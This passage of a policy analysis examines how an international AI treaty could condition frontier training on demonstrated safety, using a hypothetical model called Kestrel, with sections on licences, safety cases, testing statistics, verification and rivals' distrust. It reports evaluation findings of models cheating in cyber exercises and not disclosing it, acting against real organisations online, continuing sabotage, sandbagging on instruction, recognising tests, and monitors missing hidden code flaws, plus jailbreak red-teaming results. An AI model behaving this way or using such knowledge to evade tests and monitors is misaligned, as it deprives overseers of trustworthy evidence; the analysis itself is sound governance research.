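Raising the thresholds would be simple to draft but hard to reconcile with the reasons for setting them. In 2023 Miotti described 10^24 FLOP as roughly the size of ChatGPT and chose it because human-level AI might arrive soon. Algorithms have improved since, so by that reasoning the threshold should have fallen. On the other hand, millions of people have used models above the threshold, and none of those models has caused a catastrophe. This suggests the original threshold was cautious, but it is weak evidence about models ten times larger than today's.

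### The licences in *A Narrow Path*

Later proposals moved closer to the training runs companies were actually doing. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build stable institutions and then a science of controllable AI. National regulators would issue licences. ControlAI, the campaign group behind the plan, describes a British version in its brief *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which would give the AI Security Institute legal powers over developers.

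Kestrel would need a training licence because its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. To get one, its developer would submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system whose risks proved unacceptable. The data centre would need a compute licence, which is required above 10^17 operations per second, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers are. A company that later built a product on Kestrel would need an application licence, which it would receive automatically if the product added no significant capability.

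The 10^17 figure, equivalent to about 250 chips of the kind Kestrel uses, fits the training threshold of 10^25 FLOP well. A data centre running continuously just below 10^17 would need more than three years to reach that threshold. If the threshold were 10^24, as in the earlier drafts, the same data centre could reach it in under four months.

None of the three licences requires proof that a model is safe. The first depends on plans, the second on keeping track of hardware and customers, and the third on capability. The safety condition is in a separate list of prohibitions, which apply even to models below the thresholds. One forbids developers from building or deploying a system without a robust safety case about its dangerous capabilities. Another bars AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Kestrel is very good at AI research, but its developer could not use it for this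 even with all three licences.

### Certifying states instead of models

All these tiered schemes require someone to inspect frontier models closely, and states will not readily let foreigners do it. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an International AI Organization certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulatory systems, and leave those states to oversee companies and models. The idea comes largely from civil aviation, where an international body audits how well countries oversee safety.

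To earn a certificate, a state would have to adopt the international standards in its own law and show that it can enforce them. The organisation might also check results, as the Financial Action Task Force does when it judges countries against 11 outcomes on money laundering and terrorist financing. Trager and colleagues sketch one possible standard, under which the state must issue three licences:

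- **Models above 10^24 FLOP.** Before building the model, the company describes its training methods, data and hardware. The company or a third party then assesses the risks.
- **Companies that train with large amounts of compute.** They must demonstrate their security, follow guidance on sharing models and document that they have complied with earlier rules.
- **Data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.** They account for their chips, protect the models they host and report customers who train frontier models.

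Kestrel would need all three licences, and its home government would grant them. The international organisation would check only whether that government had sound rules and enforced them, so it would never have to examine the model itself. The model licence is the closest to a safety condition, but the design doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable or what evidence would show that a model is within that limit. States would have to agree on those standards first, and certification would then spread them, whether or not they were sound.

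The 1,000-chip limit is also loose enough that a data centre just below it could, at Kestrel's chip speed, complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The model would need a licence, but the data centre would not, so nobody there would have to report the training. Trager and colleagues worry about a similar loophole, in which a developer splits a run among several small sites, and they suggest considering where chips are located and how they are connected.

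Trade restrictions would give states a reason to seek certification. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell advanced chips to those states. The organisation could make these restrictions a requirement for certification. Punishing a country that breaks an agreement normally takes political effort, which each government would rather leave to the others. Here the penalties would already be in domestic law, so a government would have to make an effort to avoid applying them.

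Those penalties would work best against small countries that want access to large markets. They would have less effect on the United States or China, which have huge markets themselves. Trager and colleagues accept that one important state's departure could set off others. Software is also harder to control at a border than physical goods. Customs officers cannot tell by looking at a car whether foreign AI wrote part of its software. And as more companies use AI in ordinary work, a strict import rule would cover a growing share of world trade.

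One of the design's main attractions is that local oversight protects secrets. Inspectors from an international body might learn how a leading company trains its models and pass that on, deliberately or not. Smaller states that lacked the staff to monitor companies could still invite the organisation to do it. But a government that wants its own companies to win would decide whether their models were acceptable. The audit might reveal that a regulator never refuses anyone, but it would be less likely to catch a single lenient decision about a very dangerous model.

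The regime also covers only civilian AI. Trager and colleagues chose this limit because they expected military arms control to be slower and harder, and expected serious risks to appear first in the private sector. A government could take a frontier project outside the regime by moving it under its defence ministry.

### A national test to build on

Certifying a state is useful only if its national rules are sound, and American rules have fared badly. The federal order was revoked, and the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that California's governor vetoed a bill with a compute threshold.

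In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger requirements in the United States in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which Anthropic published alongside a legislative proposal. A qualified third party would have to test models above a compute threshold for risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Companies would also have to report safety incidents promptly and protect their model weights (the learned parameters) against theft.

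Amodei compared the scheme to aviation regulation and wanted the government to be able to block or reverse the release of a model. Anthropic had previously favoured disclosure rules because the form the risks would take was unclear in 2023 and 2024. Amodei argued that the risks had become clearer after the company's Claude Mythos Preview showed how much frontier models could do in cybersecurity. Anthropic's support is notable because the company would be subject to the law it is proposing, but it also has an interest in rules that it can meet more easily than its rivals.

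The proposal works as a national licence to release a model, but it is ambiguous about who bears the burden of proof. One passage says a model must meet high safety standards or stay off the market, which puts the burden on the developer. The list of measures says the government may act once it determines from the tests that the risks are unacceptable, so an inconclusive result would probably favour release. The cybersecurity, biology and automated-research tests would mostly measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Only the test for loss of control would bear directly on alignment, and it would have the same limits as current evaluations.

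Kestrel's developer could finish training the model under this law. The model would have little trouble with the biology test, but its skill at AI research and at operating computers unsupervised would count against it under the other headings, and the government might block its release. By then the model would already exist, so someone could steal it, and the developer might want to use it for its own research. An agreement on development would therefore also have to require a check before or during training and cover use inside the company.

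Belfield recommends that an international agreement start from national measures such as risk assessments and approval before training. An international agency would harmonise and monitor these measures, and a non-proliferation agreement on advanced chips would support them. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, from GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva, makes a similar case for compute thresholds, tests before deployment and incident reports that are compatible across countries. It argues that civil aviation and nuclear safety also began with narrow measures of this kind. An American testing law would give other governments specific rules to match, but China would still need a reason to trust an American tester's approval of an American model.

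## What "demonstrated safety" could mean

Before one government can trust another's approval of a model, the treaty has to define what the approval means. The drafts described so far mostly rely on words such as "safe", "acceptable" and "controllable". Researchers have proposed more exact standards. The table shows five of them written as clauses for Kestrel.

| Standard | How a treaty clause might put it |
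|---|---|
| Inability | The model cannot cause the harm, even if a user or the model itself tries |
| Safeguards under attack | Skilled attackers, given a stated number of hours, fail to get past the safeguards |
| Trustworthiness | The model could cause the harm but does not try to, whether or not anyone is watching |
| Numerical limit | The chance of the harm is below a stated figure per year |
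| Mathematical proof | A theorem, checked by computer, rules out the harm |

### How a safety case joins them

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope states which system the case covers, who may use it and under what conditions. The objectives state what counts as safe enough. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

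The five standards belong to different parts of this structure. A numerical limit is an objective. Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness are arguments that a system meets its objective. A proof is one kind of evidence, alongside test results and expert opinion. Buhl and colleagues also list "deference", an argument that other AI systems have checked the model. This argument only helps if people have reason to trust those systems.

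Kestrel's safety case would have two branches. Given what the examiners found, the branch on biological weapons could rest on the model's inability, but the branch on escape from control would have to rest on safeguards, trustworthiness or both. Because training stops at the treaty's threshold, the developer would also be using tests of a partly trained model to support claims about the finished one, which would be trained with 60% more compute.

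*Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators choose the categories of risk and set a limit for each. Developers would have to show that they stay below every limit, using technical evidence about the model and evidence about the company, such as its information security, safety culture and capacity to respond to an emergency.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and regulators of railways and petrochemical plants now use them too. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Critics say safety cases give false assurance. They are also harder to make for AI than for a reactor. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that the traditional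 method relies on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which generative AI lacks. The paper offers reusable templates of claims, arguments and evidence, which can keep developers from skipping steps but can't supply missing evidence.

A treaty that requires a safety case needn't name a particular test, which might be obsolete within a year. But reviewers' decisions will be less consistent. Buhl and colleagues warn that reviewing a safety case takes judgment, so an inadequate one will sometimes pass.

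### Inability arguments and their expiry

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe. To make this argument, the developer and outside experts work out which capabilities a model would need to cause one, set red lines below that level, and test whether the model crosses them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for the cyberattack part of such a case in November 2024. Inability is probably the easiest of the five clauses to apply today.

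A demonstration of safety stays valid only for a short time, because a finished model becomes more capable as people find better prompts and build better tools around it. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, found that in late 2024 such tools raised the average success rate on a software benchmark by almost 40%. The example safety case by Buhl and colleagues includes a margin for a year of such improvements and requires a new case once the improvements use it up.

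The other reason is that the next model is usually more capable. In AISI's tests of skills needed for self-replication, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. When non-experts used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times those of people who had only the internet. Writing a protocol falls far short of making a weapon, but a developer who claims that its model gives amateurs no serious help now has to account for that result.

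Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It released the model under stricter protections because it could no longer rule out that the model would give serious help to people with basic technical training who wanted to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model was that capable. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) counts Claude 4 among the releases that crossed new capability thresholds for such weapons and triggered stronger security and deployment measures. In a treaty, an inability clause puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the developer's argument fails as soon as the tests become inconclusive, which may be well before the model is dangerous.

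Suppose the treaty draws its line at cyberattack tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and today's best model can manage one-hour tasks. The length of tasks that models can manage would have to double three times to reach the line. AISI's 2025 report estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months, so models would get there in about two years. If it doubled every four months, they would get there in about one. AISI has since found that the pace has increased.

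Inability arguments also depend on testers having seen everything a model can do. AISI found that models could sometimes deliberately underperform when told to, though it had no evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

### Safeguards under attack

Once a model has a dangerous ability, its developer can argue that nobody will be able to use that ability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) describes how a treaty might test this claim. Testers with a good incentive to succeed would have a fixed amount of time to make the model produce harmful content. The model would pass only if they failed and it performed above a stated level of capability, so a developer couldn't pass by submitting a weak model.

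Finke draws on a real case in which testers spent 3,000 hours attacking a system. They often obtained harmful answers, but none found an approach that worked on all ten test requests. The developers then opened the system to the public, and several people succeeded on all ten within five days. The two results are compatible because, even if every hour of attack counts as an independent trial, 3,000 hours without a complete success is consistent with a rate of one success per 1,000 hours, and a popular model might face 1,000 hours of attack in a day.

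A clause of this kind therefore measures how much effort an attack takes, much like Miotti's suggestion that bypassing a model's safeguards should cost at least $100,000. The effort required can rise quickly. AISI needed 40 times as much expert effort to break the safeguards of one model as to break those of another released six months earlier. But it found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and in February 2026 it published an automated technique that defeats the best-defended systems. A treaty would have to require new tests whenever somebody discovers a better attack.

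Safeguards must also hold against the model itself. Testers can check this by instructing the model to get past its monitors, without needing to know whether it would ever try this on its own. But the monitors may be less capable than the model. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) describes a small experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a weaker model missed about half of the vulnerabilities that a stronger one had hidden in computer code.

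### Evidence that the model is trustworthy

A trustworthiness argument is an argument that a model won't cause harm even though it could. This comes closest to showing that a model is aligned. Wasil and colleagues sort the possible evidence by whether it comes from the model's behaviour, its internal workings, or its training.

Behaviour is the easiest to study. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI company and gave them chances to sabotage safety research. Some tasks would have changed the model's own successor or reduced its autonomy. The study found no sabotage, although two models often refused the work. AISI's follow-up, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, tested newer models in 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage. When AISI gave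 models tasks in which an earlier agent had already begun a sabotage attempt, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did.

Other tests that year had worse results. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model sometimes broke the rules in cybersecurity exercises, for example by attacking systems outside the exercise. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates from 7.8% to 14.1% of test runs. The models did not reliably disclose this when asked. In August, AISI disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of another exercise.

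The drafters of a trustworthiness clause would have to decide which of these results count. The models in AISI's April tests might pass a clause that covered only sabotage of safety research, but none of the models in the cheating study would pass one that required a model to stay within its instructions. AISI says the word "cheating" need not imply an intention to deceive, and some models may have misunderstood the rules. But a treaty is meant to prevent the attack on the wrong computer whatever the motive.

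Evidence from inside a model could avoid some of these problems. Wasil and colleagues propose a blind test with, say, 100 models that give identical answers, some of which would disobey if nobody seemed to be monitoring them. To pass, a developer would have to identify those models from their internal workings alone. Finke considers a stricter condition, that researchers be able to explain a capable model's outputs using a complete set of concepts that people understand. Finke adds that researchers have not agreed on how to define this condition precisely.

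### Working out a numerical limit

A numerical limit would define what "acceptable" risk means. In a 2024 treaty proposal, Barten suggested keeping the risk of losing control below 0.002% a year. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a chance below 10^-7 a year of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Wasil and colleagues suggest 1 in 100,000 for loss of control but don't specify a time period.

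The most direct way to show that failures are rare is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose each of n independent trials has the same probability p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^n. If none are seen, the 95% upper bound on p is the value that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

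For Barten's limit, p is 0.00002 and each trial is one year of running the system. The developer would need n = 3/0.00002, or 150,000 system-years without a failure. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 237,000 system-years. Meeting the limit used by Buhl and colleagues would take 30 million failure-free system-years.

Running many copies at once does not shorten the test, because Barten's limit applies to the model as a whole. If a million copies are in use, and the escape of any one of them counts as losing control, each copy may contribute only a millionth of the permitted risk. The developer then needs a million times as many copy-years of testing, so testing a million copies at once still takes 150,000 years.

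Software engineers confronted the limits of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that no practical amount of testing could establish the low failure rates that aircraft control software needs. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take about 340,000 years of failure-free running on one machine. The same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini showed that if a program's record is the only evidence of its reliability, ten years without a failure give only about an even chance of another ten.

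Nuclear engineers estimate the probability of very rare accidents by dividing the system into parts. According to Wasil and colleagues, American reactor designs must show that core damage would occur less than once in 10,000 years, which is too long to test by running a reactor. Engineers instead estimate how often pumps, valves and backup systems fail, then combine the figures. Kestrel's developer could try the same. If the model attempted to escape at most once in 500 years, and its controls failed against at most one attempt in 100, it would escape at most once in 50,000 years, which is Barten's limit. Showing the first figure would take 1,500 system-years without an escape attempt, and showing the second would take about 300 simulated attempts without a control failure. Testing the limit directly would take 150,000 system-years.

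However, the multiplication works only if the controls fail no more often in a real attempt than in an average simulated one. Butler and Finelli similarly objected that engineers who ran several versions of a program side by side could not show that the versions would fail independently. The problem is worse with a capable model, which might wait until its controls were weakest.

### When a model recognises the test

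The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If each of AISI's 297 sabotage scenarios counted as one such trial, the absence of any sabotage would put the rate below about 1% per scenario. Neither assumption is reliable if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

Souly and colleagues measured how well models can tell simulated sessions from real ones. On ordinary programming tasks, the best model picked out the simulated session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. In AISI's April 2026 tests, every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked.

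Suppose a model would misbehave only in situations it classified as real, and it classified one test in ten as real. The other nine-tenths of the tests would provide no evidence about this misbehavior, so Barten's limit would require 1.5 million system-years of testing instead of 150,000. If the model classified no test as real, no amount of testing would be enough.

The trials are not independent, because they all examine the same model. Suppose reviewers begin with a 1% suspicion that Kestrel is hiding its intentions and would behave well in any test it recognised. An honest model would pass those tests too, so the suspicion would still be 1% after a million passes. If a deceptive Kestrel would escape in its first year of use, that 1% chance of escape is 500 times Barten's limit. A treaty could make the problem worse. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that a model may present itself as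 more cooperative than it is if it infers that its release depends on appearing safe.

A model can notice a test and still behave normally, so none of this shows that current models are deceiving their testers. Souly and colleagues also point out that a model's suspicion undermines a test less if the same tasks make it suspicious in real use, because it would then be equally cautious in both. But the most dangerous tasks are often ones that developers don't yet give to models, so there may be no real use to compare with the test. Souly and colleagues accept that they might miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

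### Mathematical proof

A proof would avoid the sampling problem because it covers every case within its assumptions. Inspectors from a rival state could also check the proof on their own computers. Finke describes one research programme in which developers would extract the algorithm a neural network has learned, state the safety requirements formally and prove that the algorithm satisfies them.

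The main obstacle is deciding what to prove. Mathematicians can state exactly that a model's output will not change when its input changes by a small amount, and researchers have proved this kind of result for some systems. Nobody has an equally exact statement of "gives no serious help in making a biological weapon", because the same explanation of how to grow a virus may help a vaccine researcher or a terrorist. Better theorem-proving would not remove this difficulty, since a dangerous model could still be approved on the basis of a valid proof of the wrong statement.

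Finke says that many developers treat provably safe AI as intractable. Requiring proof for the whole model would therefore probably keep Kestrel's training suspended indefinitely. Proof is more realistic for parts of the surrounding system, such as the software that limits which computers the model can reach, because engineers can write down what that software must never do. A safety case could use such a proof as evidence for the safeguards and rely on other evidence about the model.

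### Whether a test can serve as a certificate

AISI has been cautious about what its own tests establish. In February 2024 it wrote that its goal was "not to designate any system as 'safe'". That October, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* called the science "too nascent" for evaluations to act as certification, meaning confident assurance that a particular system is safe. AISI still valued evaluations as an independent check on companies' claims.

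AISI's 2026 publications are consistent with that position. In April, it said that clean results in its sabotage tests were not enough to conclude that models would never undermine safety work in real conditions. In July, it warned that pressure to test quickly might leave evaluators too little time for high-confidence results. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, says that AI progress has outpaced several of the practices used to manage risk. AISI wants to help develop better practices, which might later inform formal standards, but it does not seek to impose requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that it has no legal power to make companies share their models.

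International guidance is more developed on how to test AI models than on what results would be good enough. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced the first guidance from a network of institutes in ten jurisdictions, including the United States and the European Union but not China. The guidance covers choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full abilities, making results comparable and keeping records.

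An institute could honestly sign a narrower certificate today. For Kestrel, it might certify that named examiners with full access to the model for six weeks could not get serious help from it with a biological weapon. The certificate would also say that this finding lapses after a year, or sooner if someone discovers a better way to draw out the model's abilities. A treaty could use statements like these as its condition for misuse. The institute could also certify that the model did not try to escape human control during the tests, but it would have no sound basis for certifying that the model never would.

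## The argument that safety conditions reduce to capability caps or self-reports

Suppose a treaty demanded the stronger certificate anyway, and Kestrel could resume training only if an institute certified that it would never try to escape human control. A careful institute would refuse to sign. An institute under pressure from its government might sign, and nobody abroad could prove it wrong. A general argument against safety-conditional agreements starts from this problem. It has three premises:

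1. A safety condition binds a party only as far as the other parties can check whether that party has met it.
2. No party can currently check across borders whether a model is aligned.
3. Rival states do not accept each other's word.

If all three are true, a condition that requires alignment either becomes a capability cap or restrains nobody. If the judge insists on evidence that every party accepts, the limit stays in place because no developer can supply that evidence. If the judge accepts a self-report instead, any developer can meet the condition.

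Several writers have contributed parts of this argument, and Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, comes closest to the whole of it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, distinguishes "red-lighting", which halts progress, from "green-lighting", which approves further steps once they are safe enough. An international regime becomes harder to design once it includes green-lighting, because a multinational body could hardly evaluate models unless the participating countries shared algorithms and other secrets. Carlsmith calls this difficult, "though perhaps not impossible", so the claim is weaker than the argument above. The claim is also mainly about secrecy, whereas the argument's second premise is about the limits of safety science. That premise owes more to Scher and Thiergart, who separated whether a developer follows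 its safety case from whether the case is any good.

### What other parties can check

The first premise reflects each side's fear of being the only one to stop. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* uses this reply to illustrate the "assurance dilemma", the problem of knowing whether an adversary will keep an agreement. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact has to work without trust, through shared warning signs and enforceable brakes.

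The premise is slightly too strong, because a government that expects an escaped model to harm its own people has a reason to obey the condition even if nobody checks. But this self-interest protects the other parties only against dangers the government believes in, and a government in a hurry may be easily persuaded that its model is safe.

There is a growing technical literature on how much the parties could check. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that developers did the training they declared, that the resulting models have the properties the rules require, that known chips did no undeclared work, and that nobody is hiding a large cluster. A sensible cheater will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to catch. If inspectors would catch a violation nine times in ten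 on three of the tasks but only twice in ten on the fourth, their chance of catching the cheater is about two in ten.

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways of collecting the evidence. Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. States could set these up fairly soon, but nobody knows how well they would work against staff who are loyal or good at lying. The other three are security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. These could eventually be more precise, but a determined state could probably get round them until engineers make substantial progress.

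Two later papers address the limits of this kind of checking. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a violation must be for inspectors to miss it, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for enforcing limits on research. The table combines their findings with those of the two earlier studies.

| Claim to check | Main method | Main weakness |
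|---|---|---|
| Declared chips are where their owner says | Inspectors, cameras and chip counts | Needs access to the site |
| New chips go to monitored sites | Tracking from the factory | Smuggling of small numbers |
| Nobody has hidden chips | Sales records, satellites, informants | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Known chips did no forbidden training | Registers of work, with samples run again | Needs computers that both sides trust |
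| The model tested is the model in use | Secure hardware compares the two | Chips may not withstand attack by a state |
| Nobody is doing forbidden research | Code review, interviews, whistleblowers | Many experiments need very little hardware |
| The model behaves well when unobserved | No reliable method | Tests show only how it behaves in tests |

Known sites are the easiest part of verification. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working beside a laboratory's staff could already make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. Koopmanschap and Barten are also confident about monitored sites, partly because inspectors who remain in doubt can have the power cut off. They expect chip tracking to work too, since only a few companies make the necessary parts.

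Hidden sites are harder to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-type chips (an Nvidia AI chip), but might miss smaller ones. At Kestrel's chip speed, a site with 10,000 chips would take about 289 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than three days to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in several of the draft treaties. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Some of the rest belong to known smaller companies, but Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands of chips, and possibly millions, have no known owner, compared with the 50,000 chips in Kestrel's cluster.

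Research is even harder to detect. Scher cites a study of the algorithmic improvements behind two leading models, which found that developers made about half of the improvements with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. Larger experiments are easier to notice, and researchers need them to learn which ideas work at scale. Scher also guesses that criminalizing the research would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

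So the first premise doesn't rule out every agreement. Verifiers could probably enforce a high compute threshold with methods available now or within a few years, but a low one would be much harder to enforce.

### Where checking stops

The second premise is about the last claim in the table. The other claims concern chips, training runs, research or the identity of a model. Baker and colleagues limit their conclusions to rules about measurable properties of models, data and code, and treat the choice of rules that would make AI safe as a separate, unsolved problem. Inspectors might confirm that Kestrel scored below an agreed limit on an agreed test without knowing whether the test measured the danger.

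Technical methods could show that the model in use is the same one that was tested, but not how it behaves when nobody is testing it. During the test, secure hardware computes a short digital fingerprint of the model's weights and code and signs it with a key stored in the chip. It does this again when the model is in ordinary use, and an inspector compares the fingerprints without seeing the weights. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought this method was one to four years away. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AISI has already tried confidential safety tests on such hardware, with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined.

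Scher and Thiergart advised against relying on current evaluations because evaluations cannot assess a model's propensities (what it tends to do, rather than what it can do) and because a developer could corrupt the results. They said that making evaluations secure would require solving a set of mostly narrow technical problems, while making them effective would be a long scientific project.

Scher and Thiergart also sketched how an international body might verify a complete safety case. Kestrel's developer would submit its plans for training, testing and controlling the model. Verifiers would rerun parts of the training to confirm that it followed the plan, and check a tamper-proof log of the experiments that the developer cites as evidence. They would then confine the model to a few secure data centres, where they could check that its monitoring software was running. Scher and Thiergart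 expected this to work once the technology existed. It would show that the developer had done what it promised, but the parties would still need a safety case that made the model safe.

Others have reached similar conclusions. The title of *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (2026) states almost all of the second premise. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) lists several technical problems that remain to be solved before countries can show each other that their AI systems have certain properties. Finke adds that the methods for verifying a limit may have little in common with those for verifying that it is time to relax it. An agency skilled at counting chips could therefore be poorly prepared to judge a safety case.

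One response is to break a broad goal into smaller claims. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) examines how to turn governance goals into concrete claims that others can check. For Kestrel, one claim might be that the developer removed certain virology data before training, and another that a monitor reads every command the model issues. A treaty could require both, and both would probably make the model safer, but nobody has a list of such claims that would together mean the model is aligned.

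The second premise is therefore correct if "check" means establishing that a model is aligned, but foreign examiners can still learn something from tests. Tests sometimes catch a model misbehaving, and a long series of clean results should count as some evidence that it is aligned. How strong that evidence is depends partly on whether the other parties believe the results.

### Why rivals discount each other's reports

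Washington and Beijing have only just begun to talk about AI safety, and commentary on their talks supports the third premise. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire predicted before a meeting between Trump and Xi that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith. His prediction is good evidence of how some American experts would receive a Chinese safety certificate, though weak evidence of Beijing's intentions. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says concerns about intent, access and verification could undermine the talks. It notes that Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the May 2026 summit, while Washington had issued no matching statement.

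An unverified safety claim is weak evidence, even between friendly parties. Scher and Thiergart rated self-reported test results as very easy to arrange but judged them to provide "very little confidence" on their own. They also observed that outside examiners relied almost entirely on trusting AI companies not to deceive them. A treaty between rivals could not rely on that trust.

Rivals accept declarations they can check. Baker and colleagues propose a scheme that begins with confidential declarations of chips, training runs and models, which inspectors then check for errors and omissions. The third premise applies only when declarations can't be checked, so it adds little to the argument unless the second premise is also true.

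### The arithmetic of a doubtful test

An example shows how much a rival's doubts can matter. Suppose 95% of safe models pass a safety test, but only 5% of unsafe ones do. Before the test, the other parties think the model Kestrel is as likely to be safe as not. Out of 200 such models, half of them safe, 95 safe models and 5 unsafe ones would pass. So if Kestrel passes, the other parties should now think it is 95% likely to be safe.

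Now suppose there is a 30% chance that an unsafe model is made to pass. Its developer might submit a different model or train it on the test questions, or the model might recognise the test and behave well until it is over. The other 70% of the time, an unsafe model takes the test honestly and passes with a probability of 5%. The share of unsafe models that pass is now

0.30 + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.335, or 33.5%.

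Out of the same 200 models, 95 safe and 33.5 unsafe ones would pass. The chance that Kestrel is safe falls to 95/128.5, or about 74%. The result is the same, but the rival now faces a 26% chance that an approved model is unsafe, up from 5%.

| What the other parties believe about the test | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model which passes is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can rig it | 5% | 95% |
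| 30% chance that an unsafe model is made to pass | 33.5% | 74% |
| The same 30% chance, but no unsafe model passes honestly | 30% | 76% |
| An unsafe model can always be made to pass | 100% | 49% |

The third row shows that a much better test would hardly help. Even if no unsafe model could pass honestly, the figure would rise only from 74% to 76%, because nearly all the doubt comes from cheating. Repeating the test would not help much either, because a trick that works once will probably work again. If it always does, passing twice raises the figure only to about 75%. To get above 90% with the original test, the parties would have to cut the chance of a rigged pass from 30% to below about 6%.

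The last row describes a self-report. If every unsafe model can pass, a pass is no evidence of safety. The probability that a passing model is safe falls slightly below the initial 50% because a few safe models fail.

Suppose the treaty requires 90% confidence. Kestrel falls short at 74%, as does every other model whose test the parties distrust to the same degree, so the condition works as a cap. The developer could ask the judge to assume that nobody rigged the test, which would restore the figure to 95%, but approval would then rest on the developer's word. This result depends on the 30% and 90% figures, which are both invented. A treaty that required only 70% confidence would approve Kestrel.

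The parties may also start from different beliefs. Suppose Kestrel's home government is initially 80% confident that the model is safe and knows that nobody rigged the test. After a pass, its confidence rises to about 99%. A rival that starts at 20% and thinks there is a 30% chance the test was rigged ends at about 41%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same result, so they may not agree when a judge asks them to, even if neither is acting in bad faith.

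A failed test is much more convincing than a passed one, because developers have little reason to make a safe model fail. With the same 30% chance of a rigged pass and even starting odds that the model is safe, a model that fails has a 93% chance of being unsafe, compared with 95% if nobody could rig the test. This gives Carlsmith's distinction a second basis besides the problem of secrets, since rivals can more easily agree to stop a model than to let it go ahead. The advantage would shrink if a rival government ran the test, because it might want a safe model to fail.

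The burden of proof determines whether a treaty's safety condition is more likely to reduce to a capability cap or to self-reports. If a project's passing result were in doubt, the limit would stay in place under the 2024 version of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, but the project could probably continue under the 2025 version.

### Partial permission on partial evidence

The argument assumes that the judge must either approve a model or refuse it. Someone could accept all three premises but reject the conclusion, on the grounds that 74% confidence justifies more than no confidence would, such as permission to finish training the model but not to release it.

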